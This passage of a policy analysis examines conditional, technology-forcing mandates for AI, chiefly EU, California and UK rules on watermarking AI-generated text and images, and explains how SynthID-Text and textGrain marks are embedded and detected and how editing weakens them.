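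The emissions law did no better than the train mandate at meeting its original deadline. It earned its reputation as a success because so much had changed by then. In 1975 most new cars had a catalyst, whereas most railroads had not finished their systems by the end of 2015 and California had very few electric cars in 2003.

### What helps a mandate succeed

Hart lists twelve conditions that make companies more likely to innovate in response to a rule, but cautions that no combination of them guarantees innovation. Three cases can suggest what to look for in AI rules, but they cannot show which conditions matter most.

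A penalty has to be credible to work, and companies may doubt that a regulator would impose an enormous one. Under the 1970 law the EPA could in theory have shut down the car industry, but the D.C. Circuit said the agency would undoubtedly never do so. According to *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008), Gerard and Lave's 2005 study of the law suggested that Chrysler may have held back on research because it did not expect enforcement, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily. The railroads' threat to stop running trains worked for a similar reason. Companies may also expect to win in court. Mashaw and Harfst describe how the US auto-safety agency, created in 1966 to force new technology, had largely given up writing rules by the mid-1980s after devastating legal defeats.

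The AI Act's fines for breaking the marking rules are easier to use. They go up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act's feasibility clause makes it much easier to fine a company for having no watermark than for having a weak one. Hart notes that rules requiring the "best available" technology have sometimes spread the best existing technology without encouraging anyone to improve on it. Article 50(2) has the same weakness, because it pushes companies to adopt watermarks more than to improve them.

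For filtering, Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. A large penalty for missing harmful content can push companies to remove too much, unless they are also penalized for wrongful removals. Penalties for poor explanations are harder to make credible because someone must first show that the explanation was poor.

Companies also need a plausible technical way to comply. Catalysts had already worked in prototypes when Ruckelshaus made his prediction, but in 1990 nobody had a battery that would make an electric car competitive. Governments can help develop the technology. While requiring power plants to cut sulfur dioxide, the EPA helped pay for three pilot plants to test competing equipment. Hart credits that program with bringing costs far below the industry's predictions.

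Text marking could become reliable for long, unedited passages, but there is no proven way to make it reliable for paraphrased text. Filtering software can reliably match copies of known illegal images, but judging new material often depends on context. Explanation is the least certain of the three. Software can produce a reason for almost any automated decision, but researchers still dispute whether such reasons reflect how the system reached it.

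A rule that covers few firms is easier to supervise but can still fail, as California's quota did even though it applied only to large carmakers. The train mandate covered more companies, and they had to make their equipment work together. For text marking, a small number of companies supply most of the machine-written text that people read, but anyone can run an openly available model without a watermark. A single unmarked paraphrasing tool can remove the marks from every company's text, whereas a driver who disables a catalytic converter pollutes with only one car. Filtering duties cover a few very large platforms and many small ones. Explanation duties often fall on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, including thousands of banks, employers and public agencies.

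### Whether a mandate can create its own measure

The main objection to the car precedent is that exhaust can be measured at the tailpipe, while many AI safety aims have no agreed measure. Regulators could measure the results of the other two mandates as well, by counting electric cars sold and miles of track equipped, so measurability does not explain why one mandate went better than the others. But the three cases provide no evidence that a mandate works without a measurable outcome.

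Supporters reply that mandates create demand for measurement. After California set up a board to control car pollution in 1961, it established a standard driving test for measuring emissions, and emission standards followed in 1966. The 1970 law required the EPA to prescribe test procedures, which it issued alongside the limits for 1975 cars. Even then, Ruckelshaus complained that companies had often used other procedures, seldom repeated their tests and rarely explained their failures. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how regulators in this period produced technical knowledge for themselves, carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates. The EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 made companies present their results in a public dispute over what was possible.

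This reply is convincing for text watermarks, because regulators mainly need to choose which edits to test and what detection rate to require. It is less convincing for filtering, because a count of errors depends on someone's judgment of which posts were harmful. It is weak for explanations, because people need them for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how to qualify next time, while an auditor wants to know whether the system discriminated, and an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other. Regulators could then measure something easier, such as whether the applicant received a letter.

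Even with a good test, regulators must enforce the rules, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests showed. A test also would not force much progress without a target. Carmakers in 1971 knew the test procedure, the emissions limits and the year the limits would take effect. AI companies have a date for marking AI-generated text, but still no common test or required detection rate.

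## The case for making duties conditional on performance

A legislature that doubts a safety method can still pass a law about it, with duties that start, widen or tighten as the method is shown to work. Companies would then have to do little at first and more as the method makes more possible.

Supporters of conditional duties begin with error rates, because these determine whether a measure does any good. Suppose a university runs a watermark detector on 10,000 essays, 500 of which students wrote with a model that watermarks its text. The detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked essays and catches 86.6% of marked ones, about what Nemecek and colleagues measured on unaltered text. It then flags 433 marked essays and 95 unmarked ones, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If the 500 students paraphrase their essays first and detection falls to 7%, it flags only 35 marked essays and the same 95 unmarked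 ones, so 73% of its flags are wrong. A duty to use the detector might be defensible if students never paraphrased, but would be very hard to defend if they usually did.

Legislators cannot know years in advance when a method will become good enough. If they set a duty to start too early, companies have to certify something that does not work, which is how compliance theater starts, while a late date makes the public wait for protection that already exists. Legislators can avoid both mistakes by having the duty start when the method reaches a required level of performance, provided that somebody can measure it.

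The obvious weakness of a conditional duty is that companies can delay it by hiding their progress, as carmakers seem to have done in California in the 1960s. Delay is much harder when outsiders can prove that a safety measure works. In California, the standard still came into force because of devices made by independent firms.

### Article 50(2), phrase by phrase

The AI Act's marking rule is a loosely conditional duty. It covers providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content", so the same rule applies to text and images even though marks on text are weaker. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that the rule exempts systems that assist with standard editing without substantially altering the user's input, and some systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime.

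The Act's duty to mark output and make it detectable is unqualified, but its requirement that the marks and detectors be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" is limited in four ways.

- **"As far as this is technically feasible."** A provider need not do what nobody can do. The phrase also works in the other direction, because the duty becomes stricter as more becomes feasible, without a new vote in Parliament.
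- **"The specificities and limitations of various types of content."** A regulator can accept a weaker mark on a paragraph than on a photograph.
- **"The costs of implementation."** A technique may be feasible and still too expensive to require. The Act does not indicate how much expense is too much.
- **"The generally acknowledged state of the art."** The yardstick is what the field accepts, which technical standards may record, so a provider cannot plead its own ignorance. But a provider with a better method that it has kept secret can argue that nobody has acknowledged it yet, which gives it some reason to keep quiet.

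Delbianco and colleagues conclude that the provision is not absolute and does not require that the origin of every output can be determined with confidence.

### Conditions in the transparency code

The voluntary transparency code turns these phrases into working rules. A provider that does not join the code must show on its own that its measures are adequate, and Delbianco and colleagues note that such a provider may face more requests for information from the authorities. The code's conditions therefore matter almost as much in practice as the Act's.

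Several of the rules in the European Commission's code are explicitly temporary:

| Subject | Rule for now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video and formatted documents | Signed metadata plus a watermark | Proof that another technique, possibly a single one, does at least as well |
| Plain text over 200 tokens | A watermark alone | No trigger stated |
| Detectors for watermarks in plain text | Providers may limit access to verified experts | More reliable detectors become the state of the art |
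| Detection of AI content that carries no mark | Optional | No trigger stated for making it compulsory |
| Test methods | Providers' own benchmarks and industry practice | Recognized benchmarks, especially ones the EU's AI Office endorses |
| Linking different providers' watermark detectors | Public instructions for using each detector | A fixed date, 2 February 2027 |

The rule requiring two layers, metadata and a watermark, applies "so long as" no single technique can meet all four of the Act's requirements. Until one can, each layer covers some of the other's failures. The duty would loosen as technology improves, since a company with a technique that met all four requirements could drop the second layer. Plain text needs only a watermark because it has nowhere to store metadata. PDFs and web pages can store metadata, so text in those formats needs both layers.

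The 200-token threshold is a cruder condition that uses text length as a proxy for reliability. The drafters acknowledged that a watermark may be less reliable in a text just over the threshold than in a very long one, but still required it. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that a passage of about this length may be too short for a firm conclusion after someone has edited it.

Their formula shows why. The detector adds up many small clues, each of which depends on one token and a few tokens before it (generally four in SynthID-Text). Replacing any of these five tokens destroys the clue. If an editor replaces a share *δ* of the tokens at random, (1 − *δ*)⁵ of the clues survive, so replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the clues. The detector cannot distinguish the surviving clues from the damaged ones, which dilute the signal. The length of text needed for the same confidence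 therefore rises with the inverse square of 0.59, or about 2.9 times, from 200 tokens to about 570, for example. A text that meets the threshold for requiring a mark may therefore still be too short for the mark to be good evidence.

A provider whose output may reach the public must normally give the public a detector. For plain text, the provider may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and regulators. This restriction is meant to keep unreliable results away from people who might misread them, and it should end when better detectors have emerged and the field has adopted them. It sensibly protects students and writers whom an amateur might wrongly accuse, but until it ends, most readers of AI-generated text get no help from the mark.

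Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generation leaves in content, so it could in principle work after somebody has stripped the marks. Because the drafters judged it too immature to meet the Act's requirements, they left it optional. This provision follows the conditional view more closely than any other in the code.

### What signatories must show

The code explains the Act's four requirements in Measures 3.1 to 3.4. Under the code, marks and detectors count as effective when people can access and understand the results. The code sets no numerical measure of this, and companies may run user studies to check it. This definition is hard to reconcile with the restricted text detectors, which most people cannot access.

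Reliability means accuracy on unaltered content and how much that accuracy varies with the content's length, subject and type. The code requires companies to demonstrate "low error rates" but does not specify how low. They must do so on varied samples, including content their systems did not make, and as far as possible on data they did not use in development.

Providers must test robustness against both ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. Ordinary processing includes compression, screenshots, swapping words, translating a text back and forth, and paraphrasing. A text watermark is therefore supposed to survive paraphrasing, even though one paraphrase cut detection to 7% in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues. A provider with that result can remain compliant only because the robustness measure applies "to the extent technically feasible". Providers also choose which attacks to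 test, based on which threats they consider plausible.

For interoperability, signatories must use metadata standards from the start because these already exist. The deadline for watermark detectors is February 2027, and signatories can meet it in several ways, including by putting a readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. The interoperability condition is more demanding than the others because it has a date, and an inspector can easily check whether a company has met it.

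Measure 3.5 encourages but does not require signatories to invest in research, build public benchmarks, and organize exercises in which experts try to defeat the marks.

Measure 4.2 requires companies to test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards. They must also correct shortcomings that outsiders demonstrate with evidence, so researchers can challenge a company's own figures. The code does not require companies to publish those figures, and it sets no deadline for the recognized benchmarks that would replace internal ones.

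### Narrower scope in California

Legislators can also leave out the cases in which a method works worst. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in force since August 2026, applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. The Act counts text generators among these systems, but its duties to disclose AI content and offer a detection tool cover only images, video and audio, so the operator of a popular chatbot may leave its text unmarked.

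The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) analyzes an early version of the bill, from March 2024, which required a detection tool that covered text and a visible notice on text. The requirement for an imperceptible mark already excluded text, and legislators later dropped text from the other two duties.

California avoids mandating text watermarks, the least reliable kind of mark. This fits Lisinska and Castro's advice to judge each type of media separately, although California still requires image marks that fall well short of "provably secure". The EU's choice gets text watermarks installed and leaves room to tighten the duty later. The editor gets a weak clue under the EU's rule and has no legal right to one under California's.

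Nothing in the act would extend the duty to text if watermarks improved, so the exclusion of text is not really a conditional duty. The March 2024 version would have required the state's technology department to review the law at least every two years and recommend amendments as technology changed. The enacted version requires no such review, so text will stay excluded until the legislature passes another bill.

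For the media it covers, the act has a feasibility clause much like the EU's and requires hidden disclosures to follow widely accepted industry standards. From 2028, camera makers must offer to mark authentic recordings, but only to the extent that this is feasible and complies with widely adopted specifications. These requirements may change. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a bill, still pending in August 2026, that would replace the detection tool with a revised one. The bill's findings describe provenance technology as "still developing".

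### Accreditation before any order in Britain

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order an online service to use a particular kind of scanning tool only if the tool is accredited. Accreditation means that Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has found that the tool meets minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. These orders, called technology notices, can cover terrorist content that users share publicly, and child sexual abuse material that they share publicly or privately. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must also obtain an expert report on the service and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate.

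The power to scan private messages alarmed the operators of encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, who cannot read their users' messages. In September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice requiring scanning only where it was technically feasible and an accredited tool existed. The government presented this as a clarification of the bill, not a retreat from it.

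Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards between December 2024 and March 2025. No service can receive an order to use a tool until the government has published standards and the tool has met them. The scheme comes closest to California's old rule for exhaust devices, because an independent vendor can seek accreditation for a tool that the platforms do not want.

The act also includes some technology forcing. Ofcom can order a service to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool against child sexual abuse material that meets the standards, so a company cannot always avoid acting by pointing out that no suitable tool exists. However, accreditation only establishes whether a tool is accurate. Critics of scanning private messages also object to the loss of privacy, and a more accurate scanner would not resolve that objection.

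### The EU's postponed dates

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, or built into products such as lifts and toys. The duties include documentation, human oversight and robustness, and most were due to start in August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards explaining how to comply were overdue, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time.

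The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the duties to a Commission decision that supporting standards, specifications or guidelines were ready. The duties would begin six months after that decision for systems in sensitive uses and twelve months after it for those in products. If the Commission never made the decision, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

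The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept these final dates and dropped the condition. Governments wanted certainty. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' views, Denmark backed definitive deadlines and Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential. Businesses disagreed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the small-business association SME United wanted the dates linked to standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates.

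The adopted law's fixed dates are the latest ones that the Commission's plan would have allowed. Under that plan, the first high-risk duties could have begun in mid-2027 if standards had been ready at the end of 2026. The fixed dates gave companies predictability but cost the public the chance of an earlier start. The European Union justified the choice by citing legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays, and told the Commission to have the standards and guidance in place in due time. The duties will begin on the fixed dates even if the standards and guidance are not ready.

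Even the abandoned condition depended on whether companies had a standard or guideline to follow, and a standards body can publish a standard for a method that works poorly. A condition based on performance would have required evidence that the measures work, for example that human overseers using the required procedures catch a system's errors.

The postponement of the marking duty had even less to do with performance, because nobody made the new date depend on better watermarks. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six extra months, parliamentary committees preferred three, and CCIA Europe wanted a year. The final regulation allowed four months, until 2 December 2026, so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market.

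### Refusing a mandate until the missing piece exists

An agency can also advise against a mandate and identify what is missing. In 2003 the US Congress, encouraged by the new national do-not-call list, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a similar registry for people who did not want marketing email. The FTC's June 2004 report to Congress, *National Do Not Email Registry*, advised against creating one at that time.

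Anyone could send email under a false address, so the FTC would have had more trouble finding spammers who ignored the registry than it had finding telephone marketers. Spammers could also have used the registry as a directory of working addresses. The FTC concluded that the registry would not reduce spam and might increase it.

The report proposed working on authentication, which verifies the domain an email really comes from. The FTC would hold a meeting to encourage industry to agree on a standard. If the market failed to produce one, the government could consider requiring it. If spam remained a serious problem once authentication was widespread, the FTC would reconsider a registry.

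The FTC's refusal was reasonable because a premature registry would have exposed the people it was meant to protect. A weak watermark can mislead readers, but it does not reveal their addresses to spammers. The condition also specified which technology was missing, so others could work on it. Even so, engineers published the main authentication standards over the following decade, and Google and Yahoo did not start requiring authentication from everyone who sends bulk email to their users until 2024. The FTC has not created the registry. Spam filters may have made it unnecessary, but the case shows that a postponed duty can easily become permanently postponed when no one has to review the decision by a set date.

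### Objections to conditional duties

One objection is that companies help to define the state of the art by which regulators judge them. Under the transparency code, signatories set their own benchmarks for now, and they are encouraged to join the task force that the AI Office will consult before it endorses common benchmarks. Edelman described a similar process in American workplaces, where employers' own practices came to define what the law required. But excluding companies would be unwise, since they know the most about how the marks fail.

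Competition could offset some of this influence. The code is also open to specialist firms that sell marking and detection tools, and these firms profit from proving that a higher standard is feasible. If one firm's watermark survived paraphrasing, the large providers would struggle to argue that no mark could. This safeguard works only if regulators accept evidence from outsiders and act on it.

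Feasibility clauses can also excuse inaction. A provider whose watermark fails after paraphrasing can point out that its competitors' watermarks fail too. If they all stop doing research, the state of the art stops improving and the duty never becomes stricter. The code makes this easier by leaving research optional, and by letting providers restrict text detectors until better ones emerge without requiring anyone to build them. Two possible remedies are a power like Britain's to order best endeavours and a review date for each exception.

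When safeguards are immature, legislators can also restrict the product instead of relaxing the duty. The EU's amending regulation bans AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Under its recitals, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Regulators have some discretion over what counts as "sufficiently", but a provider cannot keep selling a system whose filter plainly fails just because no better filter exists.

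This stricter condition suits severe harms that a company can avoid by withholding a product or feature. Applying it to text watermarks would mean banning chatbots until their watermarks survived paraphrasing, which few people would think proportionate. A feasibility clause is easier to defend where the product is valuable and the measure's failure does limited damage.

The last objection is that delay can leave a firm that takes a deadline seriously worse off than one that bets on a postponement, as the D.C. Circuit feared in 1973. A company that was ready for the high-risk rules in August 2026 paid for compliance well over a year before its competitors had to. The four-month transition for marking gave incumbents a similar advantage, because a system launched after 2 August had to carry marks immediately while older rivals did not.

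The objection is weaker where the government caused the delay. Companies could not follow standards that did not exist, and punishing them would have encouraged the improvised paperwork that critics call theater. Still, European companies have seen one deadline move by 16 months, and some will expect it to move again. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements as a block. Regulators could reduce the advantage of waiting by postponing only the parts of a duty that depend on missing standards and keeping the parts companies can already perform, such as testing a system and reporting its error rates.

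## Marking AI-written text and how far the marks can be trusted

Text watermarks work best on long, unedited passages of ordinary prose. Detectors often miss them in short, edited or predictable text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published alongside the company's own watermark in October 2026, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Some of these limitations come from immature engineering, which a mandate might improve. Others come from language itself, because a model can only embed a watermark where more than one word would fit.

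### How a model leaves the mark

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then uses a random number to choose one. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", and readers will hardly care which appears. A watermark replaces the random number with one that anyone with a secret key can recompute later.

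Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, is the best documented. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. The model calculates the probabilities of the possible next tokens, as it would without a watermark.
2. The software combines the secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a number called a seed. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same seed.
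3. The seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, these scores look random.
4. The software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.
5. The full method repeats this as a knockout tournament, with a fresh set of scores for each round. The winner becomes the next token.

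Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and in a one-round tournament the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. The software draws twice. Both draws are "overcast" a quarter of the time and "grey" a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, it draws one of each and "overcast" wins, which raises the chance of "overcast" appearing to 75%. If the preceding four words were different, the key might give "grey" the higher score instead. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word still has a 50% chance, so the watermark does not favor either word overall.

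A three-round tournament starts with eight draws. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion draws if the software played every match, so they also provide a faster equivalent calculation. The watermark slowed generation by 0.57% on one open Google model, so a large provider could hardly use the AI Act's allowance for cost to justify leaving its text unmarked.

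The same researchers tested whether the watermark made Gemini's answers worse. They sent some users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within chance. This is strong evidence about quality, but the experiment did not measure how often a detector could find the mark.

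In independent tests, watermarking mostly preserved the quality of a model's answers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open models, one from Google and one from Meta. On 500 prose questions, the watermark changed the answers no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct answers with the watermark was about the same for Google's model and 3.1 percentage points lower for Meta's.

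Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. Anthropic lists its watermarked models as running from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although some of the older models do not mark text reliably under every setting. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, which limits how much of the model's randomness the watermarking key controls, so that a repeated question can still get varied answers.

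### How a detector finds it

A SynthID-Text detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. For each token, it recreates the seed from the preceding four tokens and looks up the token's scores, then averages them over the passage. Unmarked text should average about one half because whoever wrote it chose the words without the key, while marked text averages slightly more.

In the one-round example, the winning word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases over all possible seeds. This is below 75% because half of the time the key gives both words the same score and so cannot favor either. A single word scoring 1 is almost no evidence of marking, since unmarked words do so half the time, but an average of 0.6 over a thousand words would be very hard to explain by luck.

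The detector reports a mark when the average exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Researchers often set it to allow a false positive rate of about 1%.

### Length and predictable text

In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues on the two open models, the detector found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. OpenAI reports better results for textGrain. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the textGrain detector found about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with substantially lower rates for mathematics. The target false positive rate was 1% in both sets of tests.

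These figures do not show that textGrain is twice as good, because the tests used different models, subjects and detectors. Nemecek and colleagues chose a simple detector that averages the scores, although Google also offers a trained one. Results vary widely even for SynthID-Text alone. In the earlier experiment with an open Google model, 86.6% of unaltered texts were detected.

Predictable text is harder to mark because the key has less influence over which word is chosen. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", whatever its score. Delbianco and colleagues measure predictability with the collision probability, *C*, the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities produce the same token. In a one-round tournament, the watermark raises a token's average score above one half by (1 − *C*)/4. If two words are equally likely,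 *C* is 0.5 and the increase is 0.125. If one word has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, the increase is only about 0.024, and a detector would need about 28 times as many of these lopsided choices to gather the same evidence.

Computer code offers few free choices. In the study of the two open models, the detector scored a marked program higher than an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most were also short. These results suggest that weak detection is a larger problem than the damage to code that users had complained watermarking would cause.

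More capable models may be harder to mark than the small open models in these experiments. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also narrow a model's choices. Companies could compensate with stronger settings or better detectors, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have, because providers do not disclose how strongly they apply the mark or whether they switch it off for predictable text.

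Better engineering can recover only part of this loss. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents another watermark, proves that a mark that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged cannot supply more evidence per token than the randomness it takes over. Its own watermark came close to that limit, averaging 97% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio for a weak mark on 5,169 sets of next-word probabilities from a real model. To get much more evidence from a short text, a provider would have to let the key control more of the randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike, or let the watermark distort the model's choice of words. A technology-forcing rule could push companies to accept one of these drawbacks, but it could not give them a mark that is strong on short text without either.

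### How much text a detector needs

Replacing one token damages its own clue and the next four, because the detector can no longer recreate their seeds. Delbianco and colleagues combine the effects of length, predictability and editing in a formula for planning how much text a detector needs:

*n* ≥ [*z*(1 − *α*) + *z*(1 − *β*)]² ÷ [4*ε*²(1 − *δ*)²⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾]

- *n* is the number of scorable tokens. The first few tokens of a text do not count, because they have too little text before them to produce a seed.
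- *α* is the false-positive rate and *β* the false-negative rate.
- *z*(1 − *α*) and *z*(1 − *β*) are distances on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of results lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the average.
- *ε* is the average bias, meaning how far the average score of unedited marked text lies above one half.
- *δ* is the share of tokens that an editor replaces at random.
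- *h* is the number of preceding tokens that go into each seed.

The reasoning resembles a test for a loaded coin. For unmarked text, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) around one half, so longer texts give steadier averages. For marked text, editing shrinks the bias from *ε* to *ε*(1 − *δ*)ʰ⁺¹, in proportion to the clues that survive. The remaining bias must exceed the threshold that limits false positives by enough that marked texts will usually pass it despite random variation. The threshold and this extra margin add up to *z*(1 − *α*) + *z*(1 − *β*) standard deviations. Setting the remaining bias equal to this total and solving for *n* gives the formula.

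Suppose a regulator accepts 1% false positives and 5% false negatives, the average bias is 0.095, and each seed uses four preceding tokens. A one-round tournament produces roughly this bias when the model repeatedly chooses between two words with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The top of the formula is (2.33 + 1.64)², or about 15.8. For unedited text, the bottom is 4 × 0.095², or about 0.036, so the detector needs about 440 scorable tokens, or roughly 330 English words.

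If someone replaces 10% of the tokens, the formula's denominator shrinks by a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the detector needs about 1,250 tokens. If they replace a quarter, it needs about 7,800. Predictability matters just as much, because predictable text weakens the bias. Halving the bias quadruples the required length, so even an unedited text would need almost 1,800 tokens. The newspaper editor's 120-word paragraph has only about 160 tokens, and the contributor had reworked it by hand.

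Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a simple watermark to check their mathematics. The EU code requires a mark on texts longer than 200 tokens. At that length, with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector identified about 24% of marked texts, and most of the others gave an inconclusive result. At 3,200 tokens with the same amount of editing, it identified about 90%.

The formula and the simulation both describe a one-round tournament with artificial word probabilities, so they do not test Gemini, Claude or any other deployed system. Real systems use many rounds, which provide more evidence per token. Real editing also differs from random replacement. Rewriting 20 consecutive tokens in the middle of a 200-token passage damages about 24 clues, or 12% of the total, while replacing 20 tokens at random would damage about 41%. But the model does not cover insertions, deletions, paraphrases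 or translations, which may do more damage. The formula shows how the required length changes, but a regulator could not use it to certify a product.

It can also expose an exaggerated claim. A company might reason that if 59% of the clues survive editing, its detector has 59% as many clues to work with, and forget that the damaged clues dilute the average. By that reasoning, a 4,000-token text in the simulation could have 36% of its tokens replaced and still be detected, but the true limit was about 20%. An inspector who accepted the company's calculation would believe the mark could withstand nearly twice as much editing as it can.

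A designer could make the mark more resistant to editing by using fewer preceding tokens for each seed. With one token instead of four, 81% of the clues would survive a 10% edit. But short sequences recur more often, and each recurrence produces the same seed and the same preferences, which can make the text repetitive. SynthID-Text avoids this by leaving a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already served as context in the response. With shorter contexts, it would have to leave more tokens unmarked.

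Rijo reports that in tests of OpenAI's deployed watermark, detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give a theoretical reason to expect detection to be difficult. They consider texts of increasing length *n*, in which the share of surviving clues shrinks as *n*⁻ᵖ and the chance that the model picks anything other than its likeliest word shrinks as *n*⁻ᑫ. In its basic form, textGrain remains detectable only if *p* + *q* is less than 1/2. An older method called Gumbel-max remains detectable if 2*p* + *q* is less than 1. For example, with *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.4, a good detector would find the Gumbel-max mark in a long enough text, but no detector could find the basic textGrain mark.

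OpenAI found in its own comparisons that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for them. This finding is compatible with the proof, which concerns what happens as texts become extremely long and the evidence extremely weak, and gives no detection rate for a 400-token passage.

### Two theoretical limits

Two mathematical results often appear in arguments that watermarking is hopeless. Delbianco and colleagues summarize both.

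In 2024 Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can be both harmless to a text's quality and impossible to remove if an adversary can alter the text and judge whether the altered version is still as good. The adversary does not need unlimited computing power.

The proof does not show that ordinary users can easily remove marks, or that light editing destroys them. Most people who copy text from a chatbot are not trying to defeat a detector, so a mark that survives their edits could still be useful. Other researchers have proved that certain watermarks survive limited kinds of editing. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably require marks to resist specified kinds of editing, but they should not expect the marks to stop a determined deceiver.

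The other result, by Sadasivan and colleagues, limits how well any detector can tell two similar sources apart. It measures performance by the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random text from the machine than to a random text from a person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The difference between the sources is their total variation distance, *d*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The bound is:

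AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

No detector can score above 0.595 if *d* is 0.1, or above 0.875 if *d* is 0.5. This limit falls as models learn to write more like people, which is a problem for detectors that look for signs of machine style in unmarked text.

The bound does not show that human and machine writing are already that similar. It is also less of a problem for watermarks, because they deliberately create a difference that a detector with the key can measure. Small differences add up across tokens, so *d* can be large for a long marked passage even when a reader notices nothing. Editing the passage reduces *d*. The bound is therefore a reason for regulators to ask which texts a company tested and how heavily it edited them, because a detection rate means little without that information.

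### What a result can prove

A positive result is evidence that a text carries the pattern tied to one provider's key, and so that the provider's model probably chose some of the words. It cannot establish:

- who wrote the original text;
- which user or organization was involved, because the published SynthID-Text method stores no such information;
- whether somebody changed the text afterwards or mixed it with other writing;
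- whether the provider's model produced the message at all, if somebody has forged the mark.

A negative result means only that the detector did not find enough evidence of one particular watermark. If the text is a long, unedited passage of ordinary prose, a model that uses that watermark probably did not write it. The result does not show that a person wrote the text, because it may have come from another company's model or an openly available one without a watermark.

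In short texts, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose the newspaper editor thinks there is an even chance that a 200-token text began as marked output from Claude, and that if it did, somebody has since replaced a tenth of its tokens. As in the simulation, the detector finds 24% of such edited texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. A positive result then raises the probability from 50% to 96%, while a negative result lowers it only to 43%. If the text were 400 tokens long and unedited, and the detector found 95% of marked passages, a negative result would lower the probability to about 5%.

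These percentages depend on the editor's starting estimate, which no detector can supply. If she had good reason to think that one such text in a hundred began with Claude, a positive result on the short text would raise the probability that it did to only about 20%. Delbianco and colleagues therefore warn against ever reporting a detector's score as the probability that AI wrote a text.

### Signed metadata and image watermarks

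Signed metadata is verified by checking a digital signature rather than by a statistical test. If the signature is valid, a reader can be confident that the named company signed the file and that nobody has altered the signed content since. The metadata can also record more than a watermark can, such as which tool made the file and when. But it is easily lost. OpenAI notes that even resizing an image or taking a screenshot can remove it. Missing metadata is therefore as weak a sign of human origin as a missing watermark.

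Images are easier to watermark than text because software can change many small details in an image without anybody noticing. A sentence has only a few dozen words, and changing any of them may change its meaning. OpenAI says image watermarks may last longer than metadata but usually provide less context, and it puts both on the images its products generate.

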